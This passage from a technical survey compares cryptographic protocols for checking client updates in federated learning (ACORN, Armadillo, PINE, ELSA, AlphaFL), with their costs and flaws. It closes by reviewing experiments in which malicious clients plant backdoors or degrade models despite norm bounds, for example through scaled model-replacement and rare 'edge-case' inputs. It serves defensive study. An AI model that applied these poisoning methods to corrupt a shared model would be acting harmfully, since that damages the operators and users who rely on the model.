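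The clients prove together that they know this exponent. Client $i$ sends $K_i = h^{k_i}$ for a random $k_i$, receives a challenge $e$ from the server, and answers with $t_i = e\,r_i + k_i$. The server checks that

$$h^{\sum t_i} = \left(\frac{\prod C_i}{g^s}\right)^{e} \prod K_i$$

The false mask (77, 45) leaves an extra factor of $g_1^7$, so the equation fails. The clients don't have to exchange messages with one another for this check.

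### RoFL and EIFFeL

Lycklama and colleagues built RoFL on the 2020 version of secure aggregation. A RoFL client commits to each entry of its update separately and uses Bulletproofs to prove that the entries are within range. The proofs are short, and the server can verify them in batches, but the total size of the commitments grows with the number of entries. Bell and colleagues put that size at over 33 megabytes for about a million entries. For 262,000 entries, a RoFL client sends 51 megabytes, 48 times as much as it would without protection.

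In EIFFeL, the clients who hold pieces of an update also verify it. A proof adapted from Prio, a multi-server system, lets them check a condition using only their own pieces. However, each client's traffic grows with the square of the cohort size.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reported that EIFFeL needs 94 megabytes of communication per client for 100 clients and 10,000 entries, about 3,000 times the size of the plain update. Bell and colleagues scale this to an estimate of 240 gigabytes for 1,000 clients and 262,144 entries, since ten times as many clients multiply the communication by 100 and the additional entries multiply it by another 26. Nobody has run EIFFeL at that size, but even if the estimate were ten times too high, a phone couldn't send that much data in a training round.

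### ACORN's single commitment

ACORN keeps the pairwise masks but replaces RoFL's separate commitments with a single commitment to the whole vector. Bell and colleagues also save bandwidth by packing several entries into one large number, as 3 and 1 can be written together as 0301. With 500 clients and 16-bit entries, ten entries fit into one 252-bit number. For 262,144 entries, the client sends 841 kilobytes, all but about 2 kilobytes of which is the masked vector.

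Packing requires every entry to fit in its own slot. If a client puts 250 into a two-digit slot, the extra digit adds 2 to the neighboring entry. ACORN-detect therefore needs exact range proofs even if the operator wants to limit only the Euclidean length.

The client's computing time rises almost in proportion to the length of the update. With 500 clients, a laptop took 4.4 seconds for 16,384 entries, 76 seconds for 262,144, and nearly five minutes for a million. A Pixel 6 Pro phone was about three times slower on average. The server took 143 seconds for 262,144 entries, and its proof verification ran out of memory at twice that length. The server could avoid this by dividing the proofs into smaller batches.

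How much the proof slows a training round depends on how long the training takes. Bell and colleagues measured the proof time and the training time on a laptop for four learning tasks.

| Task | Parameters | Client time per round, no input check | With an L2 proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19,000 | 1.2 s | 6.7 s |
| Images, small model | 62,000 | 0.9 s | 18.8 s |
| Images, large model | 273,000 | 20.9 s | 100.3 s |
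| Shakespeare text | 818,000 | 284.6 s | 519.9 s |

The small image model trains in under a second, so the proof makes each round 21 times longer. The text model has 13 times as many parameters, but each client trains for almost five minutes, so the proof less than doubles the length of a round. In all four tasks, the proofs add at most 5 percent to the traffic.

Bell and colleagues also developed a faster masking method, based on lattice cryptography, that adds small random errors to the masked vector. For 65,536 entries without input checks, it reduces the masking time from 65 to 17 milliseconds. With input checks, however, the client also has to prove that the errors are small, which increases the time to generate the proofs from 19 to 26 seconds. Their main benchmarks of ACORN-detect therefore use the older masks.

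### A flaw in ACORN-detect

Ma and colleagues found that ACORN-detect can fail even if every client is honest. In the joint check of the masks, a client sends $K_i$ with its masked vector but sends its answer $t_i$ in a later message. The server decides which updates to include when the masked vectors arrive. If a client disconnects after that but before sending $t_i$, the server lacks an answer for an update it has included, so the equation does not hold and the server aborts.

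Even rare dropouts would cause many failures. If each of 500 clients has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disconnecting between the two messages, about 39 percent of rounds fail. ACORN-detect was supposed to tolerate dropouts, so this is a gap in the protocol, though it doesn't let an invalid update into the sum.

Ma and colleagues fix the flaw by putting the challenge and the answers in a separate round. The server then includes only clients that have sent both a masked vector and an answer. This adds one round, for a total of seven by their count.

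### Finding cheaters in ACORN-robust

ACORN-robust finds cheaters by comparing neighbors' commitments to the mask they share. One honest neighbor is enough to expose a mismatch, but two malicious neighbors can conceal each other's cheating. Clients must therefore commit to their random values before they learn who their neighbors are, and the server removes cheaters over several rounds.

ACORN-robust takes more rounds when more clients cheat. For 1,000 clients, Ma and colleagues calculate that it finishes within nine rounds in at least 90 percent of runs if 1 percent of clients are malicious, but needs 13 rounds if 10 percent are. Bell and colleagues estimate that its traffic per client rises from 1.35 megabytes when the limits on malicious clients and dropouts are both 5 percent to 14 megabytes when both are one third.

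### Two layers and three rounds in Armadillo

Armadillo replaces pairwise masks with a form of encryption in which both the messages and the keys can be added. Each client $i$ draws a short secret key $s_i$ and encrypts its update $u_i$ as

$$y_i = A s_i + e_i + \Delta u_i \pmod q$$

where $A$ is a public matrix, $e_i$ is a vector of small random errors, and $\Delta$ is a large public factor that keeps the update clear of the errors. The server adds up the encrypted updates, which is the first layer. To decrypt the result, it needs only the sum of the keys, and a second, much smaller aggregation provides that.

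In a small example with one-entry updates, $q = 1000$, $A = 137$ and $\Delta = 10$. A client with update 3, key 5 and error 1 sends 685 + 1 + 30 = 716. Another with update 4, key 8 and error −2 sends 1096 − 2 + 40, or 134 modulo 1000. The server adds the messages and gets 850. If it learns that the keys add up to 13, it subtracts 137 × 13, or 781 modulo 1000, and gets 69. The nearest multiple of 10 is 70, so the sum of the updates is 7.

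A malicious client could use the error term to bypass the norm bound. With an error of 30 instead of 1, it would add 3 to the result while its committed update stayed within the permitted range. Armadillo therefore requires clients to prove a bound on their errors as well. For about 16,000 entries, the range proof takes 6.2 seconds for the errors and 5.8 seconds for the update.

Each key has 256 numbers, however long the update is. In the first round, every client sends the server its encrypted update and proofs, along with encrypted pieces of its key for a committee of 512 clients. In the second round, the committee members check their pieces and report bad ones. In the third round, the server announces which clients it has excluded, and each member adds up its pieces from the remaining clients and returns the total as a single number. The members must all add up pieces from the same clients,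 or their totals won't combine into a valid sum of keys.

The server can correct some wrong answers from the committee. In the main benchmarks, it can still recover the sum of the keys if 60 members are malicious and another 60 disconnect. If 5 percent of all clients are malicious and 5 percent disconnect, a randomly chosen committee has about 26 of each on average, well below these limits.

To check a client's key pieces, Armadillo raises each of the client's 512 commitments to its own random power before multiplying them. Without the random powers, the client could alter the pieces of several members and cancel the changes in the commitment for a member that is offline or colluding with it. The product would look correct, but the sum of the keys would be wrong.

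### What the savings in rounds are worth

Armadillo's clients compute for about 1.6 times as long as ACORN-robust's, but they spend much less time waiting. In each round, the server waits for a fixed time and treats late clients as dropouts. A protocol that tolerates 10 percent dropouts in total can lose 3.3 percent of clients per round if it has three rounds, but less than 0.8 percent if it has 13, so with 13 rounds the server has to wait longer in each one.

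In Ma and colleagues' simulation with 1,000 clients, Armadillo's server needed to wait 12 seconds per round, compared with 22.5 to 25.5 seconds for ACORN-robust's. Complete runs took 37 to 55 seconds with Armadillo and at least 203 to 341 seconds with ACORN-robust, making Armadillo 3.9 to 8.9 times faster. The speedup was larger when more clients were malicious.

Ma and colleagues estimated ACORN-robust's client times by counting operations and timing each kind, because Bell and colleagues hadn't benchmarked it. They also tested only up to about 16,000 entries, and at that length waiting takes up most of the run. If computing time grows in proportion to length, a client with 262,144 entries would need about four minutes of computing in Armadillo and about two and a half in ACORN-robust. With the same waiting times, Armadillo would be only about 1.3 to 1.7 times faster overall.

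Armadillo also uses a lot of bandwidth, even though it needs only three rounds. It doesn't pack entries, so each one takes 32 bytes. For about 16,000 entries, a client sends 660 kilobytes, compared with 54 kilobytes in ACORN-detect's benchmark with 500 clients. For 262,144 entries, the encrypted update alone would take 8.4 megabytes. A smaller modulus would reduce this but require additional range proofs. Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo for small models on phones and similar devices, and they consider large language models out of scope.

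The table below compares the protocols' overhead. The traffic figures, except Armadillo's, come from a comparison by Bell and colleagues for 1,000 clients, $2^{18}$ (262,144) entries of about 22 bits, and at most 5 percent malicious clients and 5 percent dropouts. The round counts come from Ma and colleagues. Neither team timed RoFL or EIFFeL.

| Protocol | Client traffic | Client time | Rounds | Server in the privacy claim | Excludes cheaters |
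|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 705 KB | – | – | – | – |
| RoFL | Over 51 MB | – | 6 | Malicious (disputed) | No |
| EIFFeL | 240 GB (extrapolated) | – | 4 | Malicious | Yes |
| ACORN-detect | 1.03 MB | 76 s for $2^{18}$ entries (laptop, 500 clients) | 7, with the fix | Malicious (disputed) | No |
| ACORN-robust | 1.35 MB | About 9 s for $2^{14}$ entries (estimated, Apple M4) | 9 to 13 for 1,000 clients | Semi-honest | Yes |
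| Armadillo | 660 KB for about $2^{14}$ entries | 15 s for about $2^{14}$ entries (Apple M4) | 3 | Semi-honest | Yes |

ACORN-detect uses the least bandwidth of the protocols that check inputs. EIFFeL is the only one that excludes cheaters without trusting the server for privacy, but it uses so much bandwidth that it is practical only for small cohorts with short updates.

Work on committees has continued since Armadillo with Lighthouse, a 2026 protocol by Garg, Kavousi and colleagues that aims for a constant amount of communication between the server and the committee.

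### Checking less than the whole update

Range proofs take up most of the client's time, so some systems check less. In zPROBE (Ghodsi, Javaheripi and colleagues, 2022), the client proves that it formed each masked entry correctly from a small number. This requires running the pseudorandom generator inside the proof. Bell and colleagues note that zPROBE's experiments check only a random sample of the entries because of the computation required.

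Sampling works well against an attacker who enlarges many entries. If the server checks 5 percent of the entries in each update, an update with 100 oversized entries escapes detection less than 1 percent of the time. But an update with a single oversized entry escapes 95 percent of the time, and Bell and colleagues point out that one or a few very large entries can corrupt a model.

RiseFL also checks the norm probabilistically, but it uses random combinations of all the entries, so a single large entry can't hide. If $a_1, \dots, a_k$ are vectors of independent standard normal numbers, each inner product $\langle a_i, u \rangle$ has variance $\lVert u \rVert^2$, and

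$$\frac{1}{\lVert u \rVert^2} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \langle a_i, u \rangle^2 \sim \chi^2_k$$

The sum on the left therefore estimates the squared length, and the client has to prove a bound on $k$ numbers instead of one for every entry.

Because the server only estimates an update's length, a client can slightly exceed the bound and still pass. With 1,000 random vectors, an update of length exactly $B$ gives a sum of $1000B^2$ on average. To avoid rejecting honest clients by chance, the server might set the threshold six standard deviations higher, at about $1268B^2$. An update of length $1.5B$ then has practically no chance of passing, but one of length $1.1B$ passes more than four times out of five. An operator can compensate by setting a slightly lower bound, but some honest clients would then have to clip their updates more.

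### Cheaters who come back

Excluding a cheater from one sum doesn't keep it out of later rounds. Armadillo's clients keep the same identity throughout training, so the server can refuse a client whose proof has failed before. If clients take part anonymously, an excluded cheater can return under a new credential. WhiteCloak, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, prevents this.

Such a ban makes repeated cheating harder, since an attacker can lose an identity each time they submit an invalid update. The ban doesn't affect attackers who stay within the norm bound.

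## Norm checks by two or more servers that do not collude

Clients in ACORN and Armadillo spend most of their computing time on proofs about committed numbers. Clients don't need the commitments if two organizations each run a server and never pool what they receive. Each client splits its update into two shares and sends one to each server. The servers then check the update's norm together.

Suppose the client splits the update (3, 1) from the previous section, again modulo 101, into the shares (40, 90) for the first server and (64, 12) for the second.

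The servers can check any linear condition with very little computation or communication. To confirm that the entries add up to 4, the first server adds its two numbers and gets 29, the second gets 76, and they exchange these results. The total is 105, which equals 4 modulo 101. This check doesn't need the group operations that make Bulletproofs slow.

Squares are harder. The square of 40 + 64 contains the cross term 2 × 40 × 64, and neither server knows both numbers.

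### Prio's test at a random point

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017) solved this problem in *Prio*, a system for computing statistics over private data. The client knows both shares, so it can compute the products itself and prove to the servers that they are correct.

The client first encodes the factors of all the multiplications in two polynomials, $f$ and $g$. For squares, the two are the same. The update (3, 1) requires the squares of 3 and 1, so the client picks the line with $f(1) = 3$ and $f(2) = 1$, which is $f(x) = 5 - 2x$. It then multiplies the polynomials:

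$$h(x) = f(x)\,g(x) = (5-2x)^2 = 25 - 20x + 4x^2$$

The values $h(1) = 9$ and $h(2) = 1$ are the two squares. The client splits the coefficients of $h$, which are 25, −20 and 4, into shares and sends these with the shares of its update. Evaluating a polynomial at a known point is a linear operation on its coefficients, so each server can compute its share of $h(1) + h(2)$, the squared length. Each server can also compute its share of $f$ at any point from its shares of 3 and 1.

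The servers still have to check that $h$ is the product of $f$ and $g$. They pick a random point $r$ after the client has sent everything, and test whether $f(r)\,g(r) = h(r)$. At $r = 7$, for example, $f$ is −9 and $h$ is 81.

Suppose a malicious client submits (9, 1) but chooses an $h$ with $h(1) = 9$ instead of 81. The difference between $f^2$ and this $h$ is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most two, so it has at most two roots, and the client passes only if $r$ is one of them. With a million multiplications and a 64-bit modulus, the chance of passing is about one in nine trillion.

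The test itself contains one multiplication of hidden values, $f(r)$ times $g(r)$. The client helps with this too, by sending shares of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c$, known as a Beaver triple. The servers reveal $p = f(r) - a$ and $s = g(r) - b$ to each other, which look random, and use

$$f(r)\,g(r) = ps + pb + sa + c$$

Since $p$ and $s$ are now public, the right side is linear in the shares. A client that supplies a false $c$ shifts the result by a constant, which could hide a constant error in $h$. Multiplying both sides of the test by $r$ prevents this, because the error then varies with $r$ while the shift stays constant.

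### Why long vectors were expensive

For $d$ squares, $h$ has about $2d$ coefficients, so the proof would be twice as long as the update. Boneh, Boyle and colleagues (2019) shortened it in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs on Secret-Shared Data via Fully Linear PCPs*. Their method is like arranging a million entries in a grid of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Each row gets its own polynomial, and a single $h$ with only about 2,000 coefficients gives the sum of the squares in each column.

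The servers could therefore verify the squared length with little work, but only modulo $q$, so they also had to rule out wrap-around. The established method was for the client to share every bit of every entry separately. The servers checked that each shared value $b$ was a bit by testing $b^2 - b = 0$, and an entry made of 16 bits is too small to cause wrap-around.

But each share of a bit is a random number modulo $q$, so it takes up as much space as a share of the whole entry. With a 64-bit modulus, the client sends 16 64-bit numbers for each entry instead of one. For a million entries, this increases its message from 8 megabytes to at least 128.

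### How PINE rules out wrap-around

*PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2024) replaced the separate bits with a random test of the whole vector. The client first proves that the vector's squared length modulo $q$ lies between 0 and $B^2$. For this, it shares the bits of only one number. After this step, the true squared length is either at most $B^2$ or at least $q$.

To tell these cases apart, the servers draw a random vector $Z$ of the same kind as the rows of coefficients in Armadillo's coarse check. The client must show that the inner product of $Z$ and $u$, modulo $q$, lies between $-\alpha B$ and $\alpha B$. An honest client succeeds with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-\alpha^2}$. If the squares have wrapped around and $q$ is at least $81\alpha^2B^2$, the client succeeds with probability at most 1/2.

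The update (10, 1) illustrates the second case, since its squared length is 0 modulo 101. With a window from −4 to 4, it fails whenever the first coefficient is +1 or −1, because the inner product is then at least 9 in size. It passes when that coefficient is 0, which happens half the time. The honest update (3, 1) always passes. A real run needs a much larger modulus than 101. A vector can also wrap around without any single large entry, but then its inner product with $Z$ is roughly normally distributed, with a spread much wider than the window.

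One test isn't enough to catch a cheater, so the servers run $r$ of them. An honest client sometimes fails a test, and the servers would learn something about its update if they saw which $Z$ it failed. Rothblum and colleagues therefore let every client skip a quarter of the tests. The client marks the skipped tests with hidden bits, and the servers verify only that the number of skips is right and that the client passed the rest.

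A cheater now has to pass three quarters of the tests, but on average it passes at most half. With $r$ tests, it succeeds with probability at most $e^{-r/8}$, so 280 tests bring this below $2^{-50}$, about one in $10^{15}$. An honest client has to abort if it fails more than a quarter of its tests, and the probability of an abort also limits how much the servers can learn.

The check adds little communication because the client proves a few hundred short ranges instead of one per entry. Rothblum and colleagues calculated the increase as a percentage of what the client sends without any check, for vectors of length at most $2^{15}$ and a 64-bit modulus.

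| Entries | Separate bits | PINE, cheating probability $2^{-50}$ | PINE, cheating probability $2^{-100}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Over 1,500% | 22% | 43% |
| 100,000 | Over 1,500% | 3.18% | 6.27% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 1,500% | 0.49% | 0.97% |
| 10,000,000 | Over 1,500% | 0.13% | 0.26% |

They also report that clients and servers compute 10 to 100 times less than with the earlier method.

The smaller error probability is probably worth the trade-off, because the client can derive the challenges by hashing its own messages, as in the single-server proofs. A cheating client can then try many versions of its message in private and send only one that passes. Rothblum and colleagues proved their error bound for servers that choose the challenges themselves, and they advise operators to leave a margin.

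### Accepting a small leak

An earlier protocol, from *Differential Secrecy for Distributed Data* (Talwar, 2022), requires no extra work from the client. The client hides its update $x$ behind ordinary random noise $g$, sending $x - g$ to one server and $g$ to the other. The servers multiply their shares by the same random matrix, which reduces the number of coordinates but roughly preserves the Euclidean norm. Each server adds fresh noise to its result, and they accept the update if the sum of the two noisy vectors has a norm below a threshold.

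The servers learn a little about the update from this. Talwar limits the leak using the parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ of differential privacy, which here measure how much what a server sees differs from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the update. The servers must also generate the matrix jointly, because a server that chose it alone could pick it to test directions in which it suspects the update lies.

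The noise makes the check very loose. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, Talwar's formula requires each entry of the short vector to have noise with a standard deviation more than seven times the norm bound $B$. Rothblum and colleagues calculate that the protocol might accept a vector 50 times longer than the bound, even if the operator tolerates a 1% error rate. One malicious client in a cohort of 100 could then move the average by $0.5B$ instead of $0.01B$.

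A variant of PINE has the same kind of leak but an exact bound. The client again hides its update behind noise of limited length, so both shares are short vectors. Each server checks the length of its own share, and two short shares can't add up to a vector long enough to wrap around. For 10,000 entries and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the overhead drops from 22 to 4.77 percent. For ten million entries, it rises to 12.63 percent because the shares need a larger modulus.

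This leak may matter little if the operator publishes a noisy sum anyway, since that sum also reveals something about each client. But the leaks add up over rounds. By the basic composition rule, a client that takes part in ten rounds with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in each has a total $\varepsilon$ of up to 1.

### Clients that supply the servers' randomness

*ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023) prevents wrap-around by having the client share each entry bit by bit. The client writes the entry in binary and splits every bit $x$ into two bits $x_0$ and $x_1$, which are equal if $x$ is 0 and different if $x$ is 1. If the servers accept only three bits per entry, no entry can be larger than 7. Each share of a bit is a single bit rather than a number modulo $q$, so each share of the update is no larger than the update itself.

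The difficulty is that shares of bits don't add up to the sum of the updates. The servers have to convert them using

$$x = x_0 + x_1 - 2x_0x_1$$

and each server knows only one factor of the product. They can compute it by oblivious transfer, in which one party receives one of two messages without revealing which one it chose. For the squares, they need random pairs $(a, a^2)$, which work like Beaver triples. To square a hidden 3 with the pair (10, 100), they reveal 3 − 10 = −7 and compute 49 − 140 + 100 = 9.

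Two servers can generate this random material between themselves, but it takes a lot of communication. With a standard method based on Beaver triples, they would exchange about 940 megabytes per client for 262,144 entries of 22 bits each, according to Rathee and colleagues' formulas.

In ELSA, each client generates the material for its own update, which takes little more than drawing random numbers. This doesn't endanger privacy, since the material hides only that client's update. But a malicious client could supply (10, 91) instead of (10, 100), and the servers would then compute 3² as 0. To catch this, the client must send twice as many pairs as the servers need, and the servers use up half of them to test the others in random combinations.

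Clients also help catch a malicious server. Each client supplies the servers' randomness, so it can predict much of what the servers should send each other about its update. It sends them a hash of these predicted messages, and the honest server stops if the other deviates from them. Rathee and colleagues report that this adds 7 to 25 percent to the running time.

For 262,144 entries of 22 bits, the paper's formula gives about 97 megabytes of communication per client, most of it for oblivious transfer. A client with a slow connection can leave the oblivious transfer to the servers and send about 5 megabytes, or leave everything to them and send 0.7 megabytes. The servers can handle the extra work if few clients do this.

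### When a server falsifies the sum

ELSA keeps honest clients' updates private even if one server is malicious and colludes with malicious clients. But that server can poison the model by skipping the norm check or changing the sum. Likewise, PINE's check limits malicious clients only if both servers are honest.

*AlphaFL* (Jiang, Zarezadeh et al., 2025) protects the sum with message authentication codes. Each server holds one share of a secret key $k$ and, for every hidden value $x$, a share of $x$ and a share of the product $kx$. If the key is 20 and a server adds 5 to its share of $x$, it must also add 100 to its share of $kx$ to avoid detection. A server that doesn't know the key can only guess this amount, and the other server will notice a wrong guess.

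The most efficient way to create these codes is to give the client the key and let it do the multiplication. In benchmarks with 10 to 40 clients and 100,000 or 300,000 entries, this version took 25 to 79 percent longer than ELSA. With 40 clients and 300,000 entries, it took 21.4 seconds, compared with 12.2 seconds for ELSA. These times exclude the work that AlphaFL's servers do before the updates arrive.

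A malicious client could pass the key to a malicious server, so the security proof for AlphaFL's faster version assumes that the two don't collude. This is a strong assumption, because anyone who runs a server can also become a client by installing the app on a phone. Compared with ELSA, this version adds protection for the sum but loses protection against such collusion.

Jiang and colleagues also built a version that tolerates collusion, in which the client never sees the key. It took 19 to 28 times as long as ELSA in the same benchmarks. Submitting one update of 273,000 entries transferred about 9 gigabytes, compared with 211 megabytes in the faster version.

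AlphaFL also keeps the norm bound secret. The servers set it to the average length of the cohort's updates, then multiply each update by a hidden 1 if it passes or 0 if it fails. Attackers therefore can't find the bound by watching which updates fail, but the servers don't learn who failed either, so they can't ban repeat offenders.

Using the average length as the bound is also risky. Suppose 98 honest clients send updates of length 1 and an attacker controls two more clients. If one of the attacker's clients sends an update of length 1,000, the average rises to about 11, and the other can submit an update of length 11. Using the median would prevent this. Jiang and colleagues leave the choice of bound to other research.

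### Two servers compared with one

Jiang and colleagues compared AlphaFL with RoFL, a single-server system that requires a range proof for every entry. With four clients and 273,000 entries, AlphaFL took 2.9 seconds without collusion and 33 seconds with collusion, while RoFL took almost four hours. Rathee and colleagues report that ELSA is 146 to 305 times faster than RoFL and six to eight times faster than Prio.

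These comparisons overstate the advantage of the two-server designs, because RoFL is slow even among single-server protocols. ACORN-detect handles updates of similar length in minutes, but Jiang and colleagues didn't include it in their benchmarks. They also connected all their machines by a fast network (10 gigabits per second, with a delay of one millisecond), which suits protocols that exchange a lot of data.

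Traffic is easier to compare. The figures below are for 262,144 entries, except AlphaFL's, which are for 273,000. The figures for Prio-style bits, PINE and ELSA are calculated from the formulas and percentages above. The number of bits per entry varies somewhat between protocols.

| Protocol | Data to submit one update | If one of two servers is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| ACORN-detect (one server) | 1.03 MB | – |
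| Prio-style proof with separate bits | Over 33 MB | Updates stay private, but the sum can be wrong |
| PINE | About 2.1 MB | Updates stay private, but the sum can be wrong |
| ELSA | 0.7 to 97 MB | Updates stay private, but the sum can be wrong |
| AlphaFL, no client-server collusion | 211 MB | Updates stay private, and the honest server detects a wrong sum |
| AlphaFL, with collusion | About 9 GB | Updates stay private, and the honest server detects a wrong sum |

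Compared with ACORN-detect, using a second server reduces the client's computing time and the number of messages, but not bandwidth. With PINE or ELSA, a client can send one message and disconnect, whereas even Armadillo needs several rounds. The servers also don't have to repair masks when a client drops out.

### Whether the servers will stay independent

These schemes depend on the servers not pooling their shares. Servers that do can read every update, including past ones if they kept the shares, without any client noticing. *Fault Tolerant and Malicious Secure Federated Learning*, which proposes single-server protocols, objects that two or more non-colluding aggregators may not be realistic in most use cases. The objection has some merit because the company that wants the model usually has to find the second operator, and clients have to believe that the two are independent.

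Rathee and colleagues concede that assuming the servers do not collude is, in theory, a somewhat weaker basis for security than the hardness of a mathematical problem. But they say that it leads to much more practical systems and that several services already divide trust this way, including Firefox's telemetry and the analytics for COVID-19 exposure notifications.

Single-server protocols are also vulnerable to collusion. Their privacy guarantees fail if the server controls too many clients in a cohort, and an operator that can register fake clients may be able to arrange this alone. With two servers, the operator of one needs the other organization's help to read individual shares. An honest second server can also refuse to reveal a sum that covers too few clients, as in ELSA. If clients receive the model from both servers and compare the copies, one server can't secretly send a targeted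 client a different model.

Prio's and Talwar's protocols keep updates private as long as at least one server is honest, so adding servers makes collusion harder. But every server holds a share that the others need, so each added server is another that can stop the round by going offline.

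## Experiments on how much poisoning a norm bound stops

Every protocol in the last two sections can enforce a norm bound. Researchers have simulated attacks to test whether the bound protects the model. Some teams found that it stops backdoors, while others planted backdoors despite it. Differences in which inputs the attacker targets and how often the attacker takes part explain most of this apparent conflict.

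The simulations leave out the cryptography. The server usually sees each update and clips it if it is longer than the bound $B$, whereas the cryptographic protocols reject such updates. The difference doesn't matter against an attacker who knows $B$, because such an attacker never sends a longer update.

### Handwritten sevens

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 3,383 people with about 100 images each. Each person's images formed one client's data, and the server picked 30 clients per round to train a small image classifier. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. In earlier experiments, only the attacker had images of these 7s, but here honest clients could also have them, correctly labeled.

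The attack was model replacement, adapted to stay within the norm bound. The attacker scaled its update by about 30 because each round had 30 clients. For example, if the bound is 3, the attacker trains a backdoored model and pulls its parameters back whenever they move more than 0.1 from the current model. It then multiplies the difference between the two models by 30 and sends the result, which has length at most 3.

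In most rounds, 90 percent of the honest updates were shorter than 2. With one malicious client in every round, a bound of 3 stopped the backdoor and hardly affected accuracy on the other digits. A bound of 5 was too loose, but adding a little random noise to the model made up for some of the difference. (This was far less noise than differential privacy needs.)

The attack also got weaker when the attacker appeared only once in ten rounds, which corresponds to attackers making up 0.33 percent of all clients. Backdooring the 7s of 50 people was harder than backdooring those of ten, because the model has to learn more exceptions and honest clients have more images that contradict them.

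Sun and colleagues warned that their attack might not be the best one under a norm bound, especially if the attacker can count on attacking in several rounds. They also tested only on digits. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeats their experiment and adds tests on text. On the digits, the backdoor worked about 88 percent of the time without a defense, and 16 percent of the time with a bound of 5 and some noise. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still worked 60 to 70 percent of the time with a bound of 10 and no noise. On a dataset of tweets, the success rate was 43 percent with a bound of 15.

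### Inputs that honest clients rarely have

Honest clients can correct a backdoor only if they have data that contradicts it. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) therefore chose inputs that honest clients were unlikely to have. They defined an edge-case set as labeled examples whose inputs each have probability at most $p$ under the data distribution, for a small nonzero $p$. The attacker can choose any labels for these inputs.

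| Data | Clients | Per round | Rare inputs | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos | 200 | 10 | Southwest Airlines planes | Truck |
| EMNIST digits | 3,383 | 30 | 7s from old Swedish church records | 1 |
| ImageNet photos | 1,000 | 10 | People in certain traditional dress | An unrelated label |
| Tweets | 1,948 | 10 | Praise for the director Yorgos Lanthimos | Negative |
| Reddit comments | 80,000 | 100 | Sentences about Athens | A negative word |

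Wang and colleagues tested defenses on the CIFAR-10, digit and tweet tasks, with one attack every ten rounds. An attacker that wrote its own updates and kept them within the norm bound got past every defense they tried, including clipping. Clipping also failed against an attacker that only poisoned its training data and otherwise followed the normal procedure. Such an attacker can add part of the backdoor in each round it joins.

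The attacker has to mix its data with some care. The backdoor was weak when the attacker trained on too few rare examples, and also when it trained only on rare examples.

To check that rarity was the reason, Wang and colleagues gave honest clients some of the rare examples, correctly labeled. The attack weakened as honest clients had more of these examples, but it was still fairly strong when they had half of them. This fits the experiment with the handwritten 7s, where honest clients had data that could undo the damage.

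A stricter defense can also exclude honest clients. When ten honest clients had correctly labeled images of Southwest planes, Krum never selected an update from any of them. It kept the attacker out, but it also kept the model from learning that these images show planes.

### How small a backdoor can be

Wang and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why a norm bound has trouble stopping backdoors. It starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. Suppose a change of size at most $\varepsilon$ to each of $m$ rare inputs is enough to make the model give the attacker's answer. Then the attacker can get the same answers on the unaltered inputs by changing the weights $W$ of one layer.

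The new weights $W'$ have to produce the old result for every ordinary input and the altered result for every rare one. These requirements are linear equations in $W' - W$. If the equations are independent, they have a solution, and the smallest solution satisfies

$$\lVert W' - W \rVert \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon \sqrt{m}}{\rho}$$

Here $\rho$, the smallest singular value of the matrix of the layer's inputs, measures how distinct those inputs are. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $m = 100$ and $\rho = 2$, a change of size 0.5 is enough. A model that is easy to fool with small changes to its inputs is therefore also easy to backdoor with small changes to its weights, and an attacker can spread a small change over many small-norm updates.

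The independence assumption is strong because it can hold only if the ordinary and rare inputs together don't outnumber the units that feed the layer, and a real dataset has many more examples than that. The theorem makes the experimental results less surprising, but an operator can't use it to work out how small the bound would have to be.

### Attacks on overall accuracy

An untargeted attacker wants the model to fail on ordinary inputs, so it can't hide the attack by limiting it to rare ones. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) studied such attacks under conditions they considered realistic for large deployments. In earlier papers, the attacker often controlled 20 to 50 percent of clients. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, 25 percent would mean 250 million phones.

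They argue that an attacker who takes over the training software on phones could control at most about 0.01 percent of clients, while one who only feeds the phones false data could control at most about 0.1 percent. They estimate that phones an attacker could modify cost around $25 each, so 0.01 percent of a billion clients would cost about $2.5 million. In a system with 34,000 clients, the same percentage is only three or four phones, which would cost about $75 to $100.

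The main simulation had 34,000 clients, with 50 taking part in each of 500 rounds, and trained a small network to recognize handwritten characters. A second simulation used CIFAR-10 (1,000 clients, 25 per round), and a third used purchase records (5,000 clients, 25 per round). In the strongest attack, the malicious client trains the model to do worse, then scales the resulting update so that its norm equals the bound.

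With a norm bound, accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point even when 1 percent of clients were malicious. Two more complex rules, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, did about equally well but needed more computation. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1 percent malicious clients, however, the norm bound lost up to five points while the other two rules lost nothing, as one would expect if the effects of small malicious updates accumulate.

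Shejwalkar and colleagues also concluded that plain averaging, with no norm bound, is robust at realistic shares of malicious clients. However, they scored each run by the highest accuracy the model reached, which doesn't reflect any damage after that peak. Under plain averaging, a single malicious update can prevent all further learning, a risk that a norm bound removes. In 500 rounds with 50 clients each, 0.01 percent malicious clients would send two or three updates on average, so the model might do well until the first of them arrives and be useless afterwards.

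Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested EIFFeL with four kinds of input check against seven attacks. With 100 clients, 10 percent of them malicious, it trained a model on MNIST, another set of handwritten digits, to the same accuracy as without an attack. Ten percent is a much larger share of attackers than Shejwalkar and colleagues think likely. But overall accuracy is a poor measure of backdoors, which are meant to leave it unchanged.

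### One round or many, common inputs or rare ones

Lycklama and colleagues tried to reconcile these findings before they built RoFL. They varied how common the targeted inputs are and how many rounds the attacker takes part in, both of which earlier studies had mostly kept fixed.

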